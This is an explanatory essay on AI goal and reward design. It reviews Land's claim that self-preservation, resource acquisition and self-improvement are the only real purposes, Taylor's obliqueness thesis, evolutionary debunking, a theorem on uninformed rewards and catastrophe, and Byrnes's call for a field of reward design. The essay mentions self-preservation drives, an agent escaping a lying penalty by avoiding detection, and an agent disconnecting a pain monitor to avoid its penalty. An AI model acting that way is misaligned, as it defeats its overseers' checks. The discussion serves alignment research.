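The philosopher Nick Land thinks that intelligence comes with its own goal. *Of Machines and Monkeys* (Pollack, 2017) quotes a blog post in which Land claims that Omohundro's basic drives, such as self-preservation, efficiency and acquiring resources, "exhaust the domain of real purposes". As evidence, he says that nature has only ever produced final goals by exaggerating useful ones. In related posts, he treats self-improvement as the greatest of these drives and argues that an intelligence devoted to it will outcompete any that serves an outside goal.

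The claim about nature is plausible, and Pollack grants that it may be true. People enjoy sugar for its taste, although natural selection favoured that enjoyment because sugar provides energy. But this only explains how final goals arise. Parents who love their children for the children's own sake have a real purpose, regardless of how that love affected the spread of their ancestors' genes. And even if the claim is true of nature, engineers can still reward an agent for collecting pebbles.

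Land's argument from competition is too weak, because competition would favour agents that improve their own intelligence, but not especially those that do so for its own sake. An agent that wants as many pebbles as possible also has reason to become more intelligent first, as long as this leads to more pebbles. It differs from Land's ideal agent only in stopping when further improvement no longer gets it more pebbles. Land has a better case against agents whose goals put them at a disadvantage from the start, such as protecting the dog, because they might well lose to more ruthless rivals. That is a reason to worry about competition, but it doesn't make the winner's goal worth adopting.

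Pollack replies with a dilemma. If nature is all there is, no purpose is higher than any other, and he is free to choose the health and happiness of human societies as his. If there is more than nature, Land can't know that there are no higher purposes. The first inference needs more argument, since some philosophers believe that moral facts are part of nature. But it exposes a gap in Land's case, because a universe without higher purposes doesn't require anyone to maximise intelligence either.

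### Goals that change with thinking

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor (2024) credits Land with inspiring many of her ideas but takes a more moderate position. She rejects two extremes. The diagonality thesis is that agents' final goals converge to a single point as they become more intelligent. The strong orthogonality thesis, which she takes from Yudkowsky, is that making an intelligent agent pursue a goal involves no difficulty beyond that of computing the goal. Taylor thinks agents' goals tend to change as they become more intelligent, but that different agents don't all end up with the same goals.

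If diagonality were true, the point of convergence would be a natural candidate for a canonical goal, so her reasons for rejecting both extremes matter here. One reason is that consistent preferences take more computation than a simple agent can manage, while a highly intelligent agent has an incentive to remove inconsistencies that others could exploit. For example, an agent might pay a penny to swap the Dock for the Library, another to swap the Library for the Pit, and a third to swap the Pit for the Dock. It would end up where it started, three pennies poorer, and with enough thought it would reverse one of these preferences. Reversing the first puts the Dock on top, the second the Library, and the third the Pit, so thinking changes the agent's goal without determining the new one.

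Taylor also argues that beliefs and goals can't be cleanly separated. An agent that thinks the Dock has a 50% chance of being open and values getting in at 10 can make the same choices as one that thinks the chance is 25% and values getting in at 20, provided the second agent scales its other values to match. Since nobody expects beliefs to be independent of intelligence, she doubts that goals are independent of it either. She considers this argument weaker than the one from consistency.

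A goal can also become ambiguous when an agent adopts a better theory of the world. An agent that wants to be in "the Dock" may learn enough physics to describe its surroundings as particles, and must then decide which arrangements of particles count as being in the Dock. Taylor knows of no satisfactory general way to translate an old goal into a new description.

Her thesis is a prediction about minds, and she says it does not imply that moral realists are right or that superintelligent systems would be good. She guesses that intelligence and values are about 3 degrees away from complete convergence, but admits that it isn't clear what this number measures. In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai replied that alignment matters as much as ever unless all mature superintelligences end up with the same values. Likewise, if a designer plans to let an agent refine a derived reward by thinking about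 it, and several refinements are possible, someone has to decide which ones are improvements.

### Goals that selection left behind

Evolutionary debunking arguments treat a reward's origin in natural selection as a reason to doubt it, even though such rewards have a long record of keeping animals alive. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain the idea with a thought experiment inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have good grounds for it. Debunkers argue that natural selection worked like the pill, because it shaped our values by favouring whatever left more descendants, regardless of whether those values were correct.

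Suppose the Dock-seekers, which survived because only the Dock had food, also believe that being there is good in itself. If the food had been in the Pit, the survivors would have been just as sure that being in the Pit is good, so their belief is no evidence that being at the Dock is good. For the same reason, designers can't show that a goal is worth pursuing by showing that evolution produced it. This argument applies only to beliefs, so it doesn't affect an agent that gets a reward for food but has no beliefs about value.

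Enoch has defended moral realism against this argument. He suggests that survival is at least somewhat good and that selection leads creatures to value what helps them survive, so their values roughly match what is good. He may be right, but his first premise is a value judgement, which a derivation from the environment was meant to avoid.

Sharon Street, who put forward one of the best-known debunking arguments, concludes that moral facts depend on our attitudes. On her constructivist view, they are whatever a certain procedure would yield when applied to the moral attitudes people actually have, so if we had evolved differently, the moral facts would be different too. This could protect evolved values from debunking for the creatures that hold them. But a new machine has no attitudes until its designers give it some, so the designers would have to start from their own.

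Dale and Saad stress that debunking arguments are extremely controversial. They consider arguments against all our values at once arguably the least plausible. More limited arguments target, for example, the desire for retribution or the preference for our own species. They add that an argument against all values would leave designers with nothing to aim for. Even the instruction "follow the true moral theory, whatever it is" rests on a judgement about which instruction to give, and the argument would undermine that judgement too. A designer who accepts only the limited arguments can keep some evolved values and discard others, but the fact that they evolved doesn't determine which to keep.

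### Rewards that carry no information about people

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a reward function must reflect what people want if a very capable agent will maximise it. In their model, the designer's real preferences are a reward function r* over outcomes. The agent knows its environment and maximises another reward function, r̂. They call a reward function uninformed if it carries no information about either r* or the environment. One example is a neural network with random weights that turns camera images into rewards.

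They compare two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot controlled by a random network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function would skilfully rearrange the world into something people probably wouldn't want. They define a catastrophe as an average result below a threshold V†, which lies between the results of these two robots.

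Their main theorem says that an agent can avoid catastrophe only if

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ v)

The left side is the number of bits that the agent's reward carries about the designer's preferences. On the right, v is slightly above the average result of maximising the best uninformed reward. D is the relative entropy between two biased coins, one with probability V† of landing heads and the other with probability v. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about, and the last term, p, is the largest of these chances. If V† is 0.5 and v is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. With p at one in a million, the reward must carry at least 4 million bits about what the designer wants. The factor 1/p appears because any single good outcome will probably be out of reach, so the designer needs to describe a long list of alternatives.

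The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that knowing how much people like one outcome is no help in predicting how much they like any other. This is false of people, who would value a vase in one spot almost exactly as much as the same vase an inch to the left. A second theorem groups outcomes with the same value into cells. The formula stays the same, but p becomes the chance of reaching a cell, which can be much higher than the chance of reaching a single outcome. Marklund and colleagues argue that p would still be tiny if similar outcomes are about equally easy to reach. How much their result matters in practice depends heavily on that argument, which is less secure than the theorems.

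A reward that varies with the environment carries information about it, so by their definition it is not uninformed. Exact empowerment is an example, since a room's reward depends on where its doors lead. Such a reward also violates the model's assumption that r̂ depends on the environment only through r*. The theorem therefore doesn't cover it.

Some other task-free rewards are uninformed. A rule that gives a reward of 1 for each new key, chosen without considering anybody's preferences, is the same in every environment. So is a reward for information gain with fixed initial weights, provided that an outcome records the whole history, because the formula then gives the same history the same number wherever the agent is.

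Empowerment isn't safe just because the theorem doesn't cover it. Suppose a rule derives the reward only from the set of outcomes the agent could bring about, and the paper's other assumptions hold, including that this set is independent of what people want. The agent's choice of outcome is then unrelated to r*, so on average the agent does no better than one that maximises an uninformed reward. This consequence isn't in the paper but follows directly from its assumptions.

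The independence assumption is unrealistic because people arrange their surroundings to suit themselves. The intact vase in Alice's room carries some information about r*, so a reward that uses such evidence can do better. But the information comes from Alice, and using it requires assumptions about how she chooses. Marklund and colleagues suggest letting the agent keep learning what the designer wants as it acts, or limiting its capabilities. They prove that under mild conditions, a suitably limited agent can do better than the harmless baseline even when its reward carries very little information about r*.

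### Reward design as a field

If the environment doesn't provide a good reward, people have to design one. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, argues that hardly anyone is trying. The reward function is a tiny part of a program, but it has an enormous influence on what the resulting agent does. Yet he estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning contains a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, while the rest covers how to maximise it. He sees the same imbalance in neuroscience, where researchers interested in AI study how the brain learns from reward and neglect the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he thinks largely determine what is rewarding.

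He illustrates the difficulty with a penalty for lying. This is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, though only the second sounds dangerous, because the reward function can respond only to lies it detects. A better derivation would not remove this difficulty. An agent penalized for the dog's measured pain could avoid the penalty by sparing the dog or by disconnecting the monitor.

Byrnes wants to find a reward function that would lead a powerful agent to care intrinsically about people's welfare, or to show that none exists. He starts from human brains, whose rewards produce compassion and respect for norms at least some of the time. This is a more defensible use of evolution than treating its products as authoritative. Evolution also produced cruelty, and Byrnes chooses to study compassion because he already thinks it is good.

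He somewhat exaggerates the neglect. Researchers have proposed dozens of intrinsic rewards and compared them in careful experiments. But most of that work is about helping an agent explore, learn or survive, and much less is about making it safe for the people around it. Byrnes considers even Silver and Sutton's proposal for grounded rewards cursory and flawed.

### Fewer choices in plainer view

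Derived rewards are still useful to a designer. Someone who assigns rewards by hand to a million rooms in a building has to write a million numbers, any of which could hide a mistake or a private preference. For an empowerment reward, the designer chooses a horizon, a set of sensors and a list of actions. Critics can inspect those three choices, change one and see how the agent's behaviour changes. In Heitzig and Potham's reward for human power, for example, the aversion to inequality is a number in the formula, so a reader who thinks the robot should care more about the worst-off person can say which number to change.

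A derived reward can also reflect a deliberate choice to leave other decisions to someone else. Armstrong notes that the things useful for almost any goal resemble what the philosopher John Rawls called primary goods, such as liberties, opportunities and income. Rawls used them to judge whether a society treats its members fairly while leaving people to set their own goals. Designers can defend an assistant that protects people's options on similar moral grounds, as a way of respecting people's choices.

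A formula can look more neutral than it is. Writing "1 for the Dock" invites the question of why the Dock matters, but a designer who writes "maximise channel capacity" may never be asked why channel capacity matters. A mistake in a short rule can also affect every room, while a bad number in a long table affects only one.

Designers can reduce this risk by reporting how the agent behaves under several defensible versions of the rule. For example, exact empowerment keeps an agent that starts in the Hub out of the Pit with either a one-step or a two-step horizon, so a designer who cares only about avoiding the Pit doesn't need to choose between them. But the horizon determines whether the agent may stay in the Dock, so a designer who cares about that has to choose one and give a reason.
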